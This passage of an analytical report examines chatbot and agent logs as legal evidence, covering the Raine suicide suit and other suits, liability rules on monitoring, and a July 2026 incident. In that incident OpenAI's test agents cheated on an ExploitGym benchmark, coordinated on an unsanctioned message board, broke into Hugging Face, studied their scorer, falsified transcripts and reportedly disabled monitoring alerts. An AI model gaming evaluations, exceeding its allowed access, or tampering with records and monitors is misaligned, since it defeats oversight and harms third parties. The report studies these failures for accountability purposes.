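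The facts of *Tarasoff* are also a reason for caution about reporting. The police already knew about the man, but they needed enough information and time to judge that he was dangerous. Thousands of weak reports from companies are unlikely to give police more of either.

### How many reports would be wrong

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when the threat is rare. As a made-up example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and in one year 100 of them discuss a serious attack they intend to carry out. A classifier catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. Human reviewers then read every flagged chat.

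| Stage | Real threats | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the user | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Strict reviewers report 80% of the real threats and 1% of the false alarms | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Lenient reviewers report 90% of the real threats and 5% of the false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Even reviewers using the strict standard report about 14 harmless users to the police for each dangerous one. Under the lenient standard, reviewers find nine more real threats but also report 4,000 more harmless users. That might be worth it if each report led to a short, polite conversation and each threat would otherwise lead to a massacre. It looks worse if armed police go to the home of someone who was writing a novel.

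The calculation also assumes that people keep telling the chatbot what they think. If the lenient policy became well known and one in nine of the dangerous users stopped sharing their plans, the lenient reviewers would find 72 real threats, the same number as the strict ones, and would still report 5,000 harmless people. Other users would stop confiding in the chatbot too, including people who might have been talked out of their plans. The evidence for this effect is indirect, and nobody seems to have measured it among chatbot users. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that people read fewer sensitive Wikipedia articles after the Snowden revelations about government surveillance, and that some patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians for fear of coercion.

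Companies can warn users, restrict their accounts or point them to counselling without calling the police. But after the Tumbler Ridge account was banned, its owner used another one. OpenAI now lets users name a trusted contact, whom it can alert about possible self-harm after a human review, without sharing the transcript.

OpenAI could replace the invented numbers in the table with real ones if it kept its reviewers' decisions and asked the police what became of each report. It would then know how many reports were mistaken, though not how many threats it had missed. Without these figures, legal risk is likely to push companies towards the lenient standard. The Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI over the report it didn't make, but a user whom the police question because of a mistaken report may never find out that the company reported them.

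## Injury and death suits: chat logs as proof of what a company knew

OpenAI has admitted that its staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge killer's flagged account before the attack. That admission gives the families suing the company an advantage, because most people who sue over harm from a chatbot have to infer what the company knew from whatever logs they can find.

In the best-known case, Raine v. OpenAI, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They say that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users about it and was negligent. The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, selected the chats described in their *First Amended Complaint*, and no jury has evaluated their account.

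### What Adam Raine's parents found

Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety, and by March 2025 about his attempts to end his life. His parents learned of this only after his death, when they searched his devices.

The lawyers quote exchanges in which ChatGPT detected the danger but continued the conversation. In March, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so somebody would find it and stop him. ChatGPT's reply discouraged this and included the line "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." On another day, it responded to a dangerous question with crisis resources, then answered the question after he said he was building a character. The bookkeeper with the novel could truthfully have given the same explanation. Only earlier messages, of which ChatGPT had months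 in Adam's case, distinguish the two users.

The complaint also contains these counts:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 90% | 23 |
| Self-harm score of his last photograph, which showed the means he used | 0% |

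The number of times ChatGPT mentioned suicide is weaker evidence than it seems, because it probably includes replies that recommend a suicide hotline. The flags are better evidence, especially since they rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, though fewer than half scored above 50%. At the 80% threshold used by the bookkeeper's provider, between 23 and 181 messages would have gone to a human reviewer. Even 23 from one teenager should have prompted someone to look at the account.

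It isn't clear where the scores came from. ChatGPT doesn't show them to users, so they were probably not on Adam's devices. But OpenAI lets outside developers use its Moderation API, which scores text and images for risk, and the lawyers cite it for the 0% score. They may have run his messages through it after his death. In that case the 377 flags would show what OpenAI's software could detect, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did detect. The parents say the scoring happened in real time, and OpenAI's own records should show whether it did.

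### OpenAI's reading of the same chats

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. According to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, the company also blamed misuse of the product and invoked Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. The Section 230 defence looks weaker for a chatbot because it composes its own replies.

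OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had used "selective portions" of the chats. It filed the transcripts under seal and said in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Some of the evidence helps OpenAI on one issue and hurts it on another. Adam told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This supports OpenAI's claim that something other than ChatGPT caused his death, but it also shows that ChatGPT had information about how long he had been in danger. OpenAI can count ChatGPT's referrals to help only because the chats still exist. Those referrals also help its defense, but each one suggests that the model had detected signs of a crisis.

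Raine has since become part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all of the suits concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims, over people aged 16 to 48, among the eight cases discussed in the lawyers' motion.

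*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reported that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. It was still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

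### Plaintiffs who cannot see the chats

The Raines could open their son's devices, but a person harmed by somebody else's use of ChatGPT usually can't open that user's devices. In August 2025 a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two resulting suits. Soelberg's estate is a plaintiff in the federal suit, which is going ahead. A bank acting for Adams's estate brought the other in California, and her estate says OpenAI declined to give it Soelberg's full chat history. He had posted videos that showed some of the chats, but they are a poor substitute for the full log because he chose what to show.

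The two estates may have different rights. In Ajemian v. Yahoo (2017), a case about email, the highest court in Massachusetts held that a dead man's representatives could consent to disclosure on his behalf. If courts extend this to chatbots, Soelberg's estate could authorise OpenAI to release his chats, but his victim's estate would need his estate's cooperation or a court order against OpenAI.

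A living user is even less likely to cooperate. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe accused OpenAI of ignoring warnings about her former boyfriend, who had used ChatGPT to write pseudo-psychological reports about her and had sent them to people she knew. According to Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI's software deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Within two days a member of the safety team decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored the account, although one of his chats was titled "Violence list expansion". She reported him herself that November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing more. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

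Doe has never had direct access to his logs. Her lawyers worked from the reports he sent her, his descriptions of the chats, and emails with OpenAI he had copied to her. If he had shared less with her, she might not have known about the flag. Days after she sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

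### R.K.C.'s chats in the hands of the defence

R.K.C. sued companies over social media addiction. They had nothing to do with ChatGPT, but they obtained his conversations with it, some from when he was 14. One of his lawyers, Mike Morgan, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that a 15-year-old may type things "he may not say to a therapist, a parent, or a friend". The teenager doesn't realise that a defence expert may read them.

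By late July 2026, R.K.C. had settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and dropped his claim against Meta. His lawyers cited, among other things, doubts about whether he could endure a weeks-long trial. The companies denied his allegations.

A defendant can search a plaintiff's chat logs for other causes of distress, as OpenAI did with Adam Raine's chats, so some injured people will presumably choose not to sue.

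### The argument for looking away

Suits like Raine and Doe suggest an uncomfortable piece of advice that a lawyer might give an AI company:

1. A safety flag shows that the company had notice of a danger.
2. Notice makes the company more likely to be liable if harm follows.
3. A company that monitors less collects fewer flags, and so has less notice.
4. A company that monitors less is therefore safer in court.

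OpenAI's defence in another case shows why this is tempting. A woman sued the company in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it much harder to argue this about the man in Doe's case, because an employee had reviewed and restored his account.

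Each of the premises is only partly true.

A company normally knows what its employees know, but it is unsettled whether a classifier's score that no employee has read also counts. False alarms are a good practical reason for doubt, because they would greatly outnumber real dangers at ChatGPT's scale. More than 900 million people used it each week in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence of notice than a single flag, and a human review is stronger still. The passages on monitoring in the Edelson PC complaint for the Raines don't identify any employee who read Adam's chats, whereas Doe's whole case depends on an employee who allegedly read her stalker's. Human review therefore creates the greatest legal exposure, but it is also when somebody can correct the classifier's mistakes.

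Besides proving notice, a plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty to act and that its failure to act caused the harm. OpenAI disputes the duty in the Florida State case and causation in Raine. A record of notice can also help a defendant. If a reviewer had read Adam's messages in March and arranged for someone to contact his parents, the flag would have been strong evidence for OpenAI.

**Less monitoring does not always mean less notice.** Warnings also arrive from outside, as Doe's report did, and in much of negligence law a company is liable for dangers it should have known about. The California Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in Ortega v. Kmart (2001), in which a shopper slipped on a puddle of milk and nobody could prove how long it had been there. The court held that if the store had not inspected the spot within a reasonable time, jurors could infer that the milk had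 been there long enough for staff to find it.

Courts have not decided whether AI companies have a similar duty to inspect conversations. Unlike a shopkeeper checking his own floor, an AI company would be reading its customers' private messages. Even if courts find no general duty, under an older rule someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. A company that scans for suicidal messages and handles them badly could then lose to plaintiffs who would have no claim against a competitor that never scanned.

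### Claims that do not depend on knowledge

The Raines' design-defect claim largely avoids this problem. Under California's strict liability rules, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by its defective product even if it didn't know about the defect. Since Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a plaintiff who shows that a design caused an injury can make the company prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company with no monitoring data would find that hard to prove.

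A court first has to treat the chatbot as a product. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, faced a similar suit over a death before OpenAI did. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's free speech defence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

A company's own tests can still help to prove the defect. The Raines' lawyers note that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on a test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it with whole conversations instead of single questions, the score fell to 73.5%. OpenAI published the lower figure in August 2025, and it is now in the complaint. The parents would have had a design claim without that figure, because they have the chats and an expert could test how the model behaves in long conversations.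 If OpenAI had declined to run the harder test, the parents' case would have been more expensive, but OpenAI would not have gained a defence.

Punitive damages in California, by contrast, require something close to deliberate wrongdoing, such as conscious disregard of other people's safety, and Doe's lawyers use almost exactly those words about OpenAI. A flag that a reviewer saw and dismissed is the obvious evidence of such disregard, and a company that never reviewed its users' chats has no such evidence to hand over.

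### Duties to detect, and records that never existed

Legislators can make companies liable for failing to look for signs that users are at risk. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, it must also report the number of these referrals each year. People injured by a violation can sue. A similar New York law requires a protocol for detecting suicidal messages but leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

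These laws came too late for Adam Raine, but they could matter in later suits through negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a plaintiff use the breach of a safety statute as proof of carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy found negligence per se claims, based on the laws then in force, in four of the eight cases in the coordination motion. A company that doesn't monitor would already be in breach when such a case began. But if a statute requires only a protocol and an annual count, companies may do nothing more. An operator could comply with a crude keyword filter that shows a hotline number, without ever learning whether it made anyone safer.

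Penalties for missing evidence do less to discourage companies from remaining ignorant, because a score that nobody calculated was never a record. The reasoning in Ortega helps plaintiffs more, because the missing inspection in that case was itself the evidence. But that reasoning applies only where the defendant had a duty to inspect, so a company would need a duty to detect before a court could infer anything useful from a missing record.

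### Florida's case about promises

Florida's suit depends less on what any one user typed. The state sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 and wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It compares OpenAI's advertisements and its assurances to parents with examples of what ChatGPT did, including wildly false statements found in a review of 47,000 conversations.

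Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their central accusation is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and that the states cite whistleblowers as evidence that it should have known better. Many of the same claims will now go before courts in nine states.

A company's public promise of safety looks dishonest if the company has internal evidence that its safeguards fail, which gives it another reason not to look for such evidence. But it can reduce this risk by promising less or by publishing what it finds. Ignorance also offers limited protection under Florida's statute, because civil penalties for wilful deception apply to a business that should have known its conduct was deceptive.

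### Proof that only the company holds

A rule about what a company should have known helps an injured person only if she can prove what the company would have found. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied past and current disputes to see why this is difficult. They use "privatization of proof" to mean that a private company controls the evidence and can demand a justification for access that the other side cannot give without the evidence, which they call a Catch-22. Doe would have been in this position without the copied emails, because she would have needed some reason to think the safety team's notes existed before she could demand them.

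The researchers list seven things that AI companies have and their opponents usually lack: the models, the data, the documentation, the user logs, expertise, computing power and the infrastructure to run tests. A company may also update or retire the model that did the harm before anyone can examine it. Companies resist disclosure by arguing that a general description of the system is enough, that the system's role was minor, or that disclosure would expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or cost too much.

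Their clearest numbers come from criminal trials involving TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures. Defendants sought its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one of the exceptions, State v. Pickett, the defence could support its request by pointing to flaws in a similar program, which had been discovered only because a judge in another case had ordered the release of that program's code.

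The 21 refusals involved source code for DNA software rather than a dead teenager's chats, so they don't predict what will happen in San Francisco. The New York Times and its fellow publishers obtained more than 100 million conversations from OpenAI, but they could pay for years of litigation and several experts, which few bereaved families can do alone. Coordination should help, since 33 sets of plaintiffs can share the cost of one expert and one dispute over access.

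Cen and colleagues suggest that courts treat some kinds of access as interchangeable. Someone who cannot inspect a model may learn nearly as much from user logs, permission to query the model and enough computing power to query it many times. The Raines' flag counts may be an example. By running Adam's messages through a public scoring service, his parents' lawyers could have estimated what OpenAI's classifiers would report without seeing any internal records. But outside testing can't show whether an employee opened the account or, if so, why she closed it.

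The researchers also propose that judges apply a three-part test of relevance, proportionality and necessity, with the legal claim setting a baseline for access. Under this test, Doe's claim that OpenAI ignored a warning would entitle her at least to the flag and the reviewer's notes, while a design claim would call for a way to test the model. The test is sensible, but it only governs access to existing evidence, so it can't help the family of someone whose chatbot provider never reviewed their chats.

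### Which rules reward detection

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Two companies each have ten users who will die by suicide if nobody intervenes. Company A monitors its chats, flags all ten users and saves six. A seventh dies because a reviewer carelessly closes the file, and nothing could have saved the other three. Company B doesn't monitor its chats, and all ten die. The table shows how many deaths each company would be liable for if every family sued and could prove its case.

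| Liability rule | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it knew of the danger, or had chosen to monitor, and was careless | 1 | 0 |
| Liable if it should have known, or if a statute required it to detect the danger | 1 | 7 |
| Strictly liable, assuming a defective design contributed to every death | 4 | 10 |

Under a rule based on actual knowledge, Company A is worse off in court than Company B, even though A saved six people and B saved nobody. Punitive damages could widen the gap. The other two rules favour monitoring, and strict liability also gives both companies a reason to make the chatbot itself safer.

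The advantage disappears if the families of Company B's users can't prove their cases. Suppose that, without flags or reviewers' notes, each of the seven families with a good claim under the second rule has only a one-in-ten chance of showing what monitoring would have found. Company B would then be liable for 0.7 deaths on average, still fewer than Company A. A duty to monitor would therefore need to be paired with something like the inference in Ortega, so that a company that failed to monitor would have to show that monitoring would have made no difference.

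## The Hugging Face break-in: agent transcripts as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had stored long transcripts of what the agents did and wrote, but by its own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In lawsuits over chatbot deaths, by contrast, families often struggle to show what the company would have found if it had looked.

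The attack grew out of an OpenAI test of hacking ability that used the ExploitGym benchmark. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string, or flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit as instructed, and agents stuck with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents met on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents took roughly 17,600 actions over two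 and a half days.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model for the analysis.

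For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way would show agents that intruded, but not how many others saw the plans and stayed out. After the investigators pointed out that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI searched for all the agents that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. Without duplicates, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw reasoning text. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack had taken part in it.

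To check whether anything was missing, they then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they could read a bit over 90% of that activity. Anyone who receives transcripts from a company in a lawsuit could run the same check, provided the company also hands over a second record to compare them with.

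Reading the material was harder. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also mistook an agent's name, which appeared repeatedly, for a phase of a project until their third visit. A lawyer cross-examining the investigators would emphasize both problems.

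### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July. That left out the message boards its agents had used in training since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned fixes would help.

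OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues gave the company a private version with over 100 passages of raw reasoning text. OpenAI let them publish only 30, citing its intellectual property, so they paraphrased others. They say the report notes any other redaction that was important to their conclusions.

They add in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their findings. The admission does them credit, but it suggests they would have written a somewhat different report if they hadn't been worried about future access.

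### Motive and coordination

In the first weeks, most people thought the motive was theft. A 3 August letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states described the intrusion as "intended to steal an answer key".

The transcripts suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so most had little use for stolen answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got perfect marks by handing in the flags they already had.

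This would have been very hard to guess from Hugging Face's records, which would show an intruder downloading private data. Theft fully accounts for those actions, and only the reasoning text and the messages suggest another explanation.

The evidence of coordination is stronger because it rests mainly on messages the investigators could count and trace. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, occasionally after other agents had pressed them to.

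It is less clear why the agents went along with the attack. Their reasoning text described it as unethical and outside their task, but also as a way of helping the group. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why they accepted assignments so readily, but the agreement didn't let the investigators pursue it. The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They think something external shut the agents down, in which case nobody can say how far the attack would have gone.

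### A log that its subject can alter

The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests that were easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out, so 7% is a minimum.

A judge would probably still admit such a transcript under the low standard for authentication, because it is the record OpenAI's system made even if a few entries are false. Finding someone willing to certify in writing that the system produces accurate results would be harder, and jurors could still disbelieve the transcript. Security footage of a burglary is good evidence partly because the burglar couldn't edit it. If an agent can change its own log, the log is weak evidence of what the agent did, even when nobody can identify a false entry.

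The usual technical safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone edits the contents. It can show that a transcript hasn't changed since the company stored it, but an entry that was false from the start would get a valid fingerprint too. A second record that the agent can't reach is more useful. Hugging Face's forensic analysis served this purpose, so the evidence of the attack's scale doesn't depend on OpenAI's transcripts. Likewise, if the plumbing firm's agent had recorded a payment of $480 instead of $4,800, the bank statement would have exposed the error.

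Wherever the investigators found an explanation for the tampering, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a human reader. An entry that shows an agent obeying the rules therefore deserves more suspicion than one that shows it cheating. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning text, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Their stated motives in this incident may therefore be more reliable than the record of their actions, though most lawyers would expect the reverse.

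### What the states asked for

In their letter of 3 August, the attorneys general listed eleven classes of material that OpenAI should preserve. These included everything relating to the intrusion, the unreleased model, any earlier unauthorised access, notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, and staff concerns about testing. The phrase "all materials relating in any way" to the intrusion plainly covers transcripts, though the letter doesn't name them. The attorneys general warned of spoliation sanctions if OpenAI failed to comply. Their letter has less force than a court's preservation order, but after receiving it OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect litigation.

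Alabama went further three weeks later. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced an inquiry into possible breaches of the state's consumer protection laws. The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including one for all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it. It defines documents to include every draft and version. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI has to identify who destroyed it, when and why.

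The instructions were evidently written for emails. Unless the state agrees otherwise, OpenAI must supply letter-sized page images with searchable text. At 500 words a page, a million tokens would fill about 1,500 pages. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would fill 3.9 million pages. Alabama would need to use AI to read them, as METR did, and could face a bill similar to METR's.

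Alabama also wants the name of every OpenAI employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request has no date limit. Investigators need witnesses, and Alabama had already signed the August letter demanding whistleblower protection. But an engineer who expects her name to reach a state investigator may raise her next concern aloud instead of in writing, and OpenAI's own safety team would then lose the record too.

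OpenAI's spokesperson told CNN that the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers. According to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company promised to give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings.

California opened its investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state served an investigative subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The investigation led to a lawsuit on 16 November, in which Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety.

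Bonta's case draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the company's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta also uses OpenAI's report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

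Bonta says his office's subpoenas produced only public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta and had published detailed technical and independent reports. The spokesperson also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

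If Bonta's account is right, three private researchers saw about 1,300 unredacted transcripts by agreement, while a state with subpoena power received a few dozen redacted messages. This is probably because METR accepted OpenAI's limits on scope and publication and had no power to seek penalties. As a result, the people who know most about the incident can't order anyone to act on it. Aviation and medicine have tried to avoid this problem by legally protecting some safety investigations.

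METR's published chronology may help California support Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to Wijk and colleagues, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June, and their activity caused an outage there on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, dealt with the vulnerability and approved a restart on 7 July. OpenAI can argue that it found and fixed a fault, but California can answer that agents were messaging one another again within a day.

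### Whose intent?

Federal computer crime law generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission, so a human hacker's diary recording that he knew he was doing wrong and went ahead would give prosecutors most of their case. Some of the agents' reasoning text contains similar statements, but a court can't convict an AI agent, and no established rule treats a model's reasoning as its developer's state of mind. An employee's knowledge would count as OpenAI's, but nothing public suggests that any employee read these passages during the attack. The agents' instructions also help OpenAI on the question of intent, because they allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw in the target program.

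Reasoning text is more useful for proving carelessness. It can show how an impossible task led to cheating and then to an attack. If a warning appeared in the transcripts days before the attack, they can also show what a monitor would have caught. California doesn't need to prove that the agents intended anything, because its claims concern what OpenAI did and what it told the public.

All of these uses depend on the text reflecting what drove the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A transcript with no sign of a bad motive is therefore weak evidence that the agent had none. An explicit admission is better evidence, especially if the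 agent then acts accordingly, as the Hugging Face agents did when they spent days researching the scorer.

The agents' agreement about the motive is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 700 people would be. Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, and they were reading one another's messages, so their explanations are closer to one witness's repeated account.

Jurors may also read too much into the agents' style. When one agent discovered the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" From a person, that would suggest excitement, but a model trained on human writing may produce the phrase for other reasons. The investigators found other passages obscure and marked parts of some paraphrases as uncertain.

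### The temptation to clean up the reasoning

A company's lawyers could conclude from this case that reasoning text is a liability. They might advise deleting it sooner, showing outsiders only summaries, or training the model not to write anything incriminating. Sanctions for lost evidence would not apply to that kind of training.

It would also do the most harm to oversight. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor read its reasoning text and found plans to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned not to write about it. A transcript from such a model would look better in court, but a safety team reading it would miss the cheating.

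There seems to be no public evidence that a developer has done this because of legal risk, and companies have other reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited competition, among other things, when it hid raw reasoning from ChatGPT users in 2024, and it gave METR a similar reason for the limit of 30 passages. Its conduct in August points against a legal motive, since METR's second and third visits came after the attorneys general had threatened sanctions, and on the third OpenAI handed over far more reasoning text than before.

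Researchers disagree about how long reasoning text will stay readable. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that changes in training could make this text uninformative. But Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, had not materially changed this at the scale they studied. The July 2026 transcripts were mostly intelligible, with some passages that nobody could interpret, which is roughly what one would expect from both papers.

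A developer that cleaned up its models' reasoning would also lose evidence in its favour. Without the reasoning text, OpenAI would have had to explain thousands of hostile actions with no good answer to the charge that its agents were stealing. It would also have found it harder to show that the agents understood their instructions and disregarded them.

### METR's proposal for incident records

Before it began work at OpenAI, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones. It wanted independent researchers to lead those investigations, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, a report METR published in May with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. The table compares what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs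 with what it got in August.

| METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI said the other model was unavailable to its own researchers too |
| See complete transcripts | About 1,300, many with small gaps, from searches that OpenAI ran |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
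| Judge whether the planned fixes address the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

Critics of this access can point out that OpenAI chose the dates, ran the searches and vetted the text. Bonta already dismisses the company's statements about the attack as "self-serving". The most serious limitation is that the access excluded training. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed in detail what the agents did, but a root-cause investigation would have to explain how OpenAI came to build agents that behaved this way.

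Part of the early history may be unrecoverable. Agents were already leaving one another messages in June, but OpenAI erased them on 6 July when it switched to a fresh copy of the agents' system while dealing with the vulnerability. OpenAI had an urgent security problem and probably no reason yet to expect a lawsuit, so the loss is unlikely to count as spoliation. A standing rule to copy affected data before any repair would have preserved the messages for both OpenAI's engineers and fifteen attorneys general.

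## The EU AI Act and the GDPR: duties to keep logs and to delete data

The American duty to preserve evidence began too late to save the agents' messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as a product that can be unsafe, and requires the companies that make and use certain AI systems to keep logs from the first day, whether or not anyone is likely to sue. But the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires the same companies to limit the personal data they collect and to delete it when they no longer need it.

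### Which systems must keep logs

The Act's duty to keep logs covers "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them by use, including credit scoring, education, policing and hiring. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) quotes the entry on hiring, which covers tools meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

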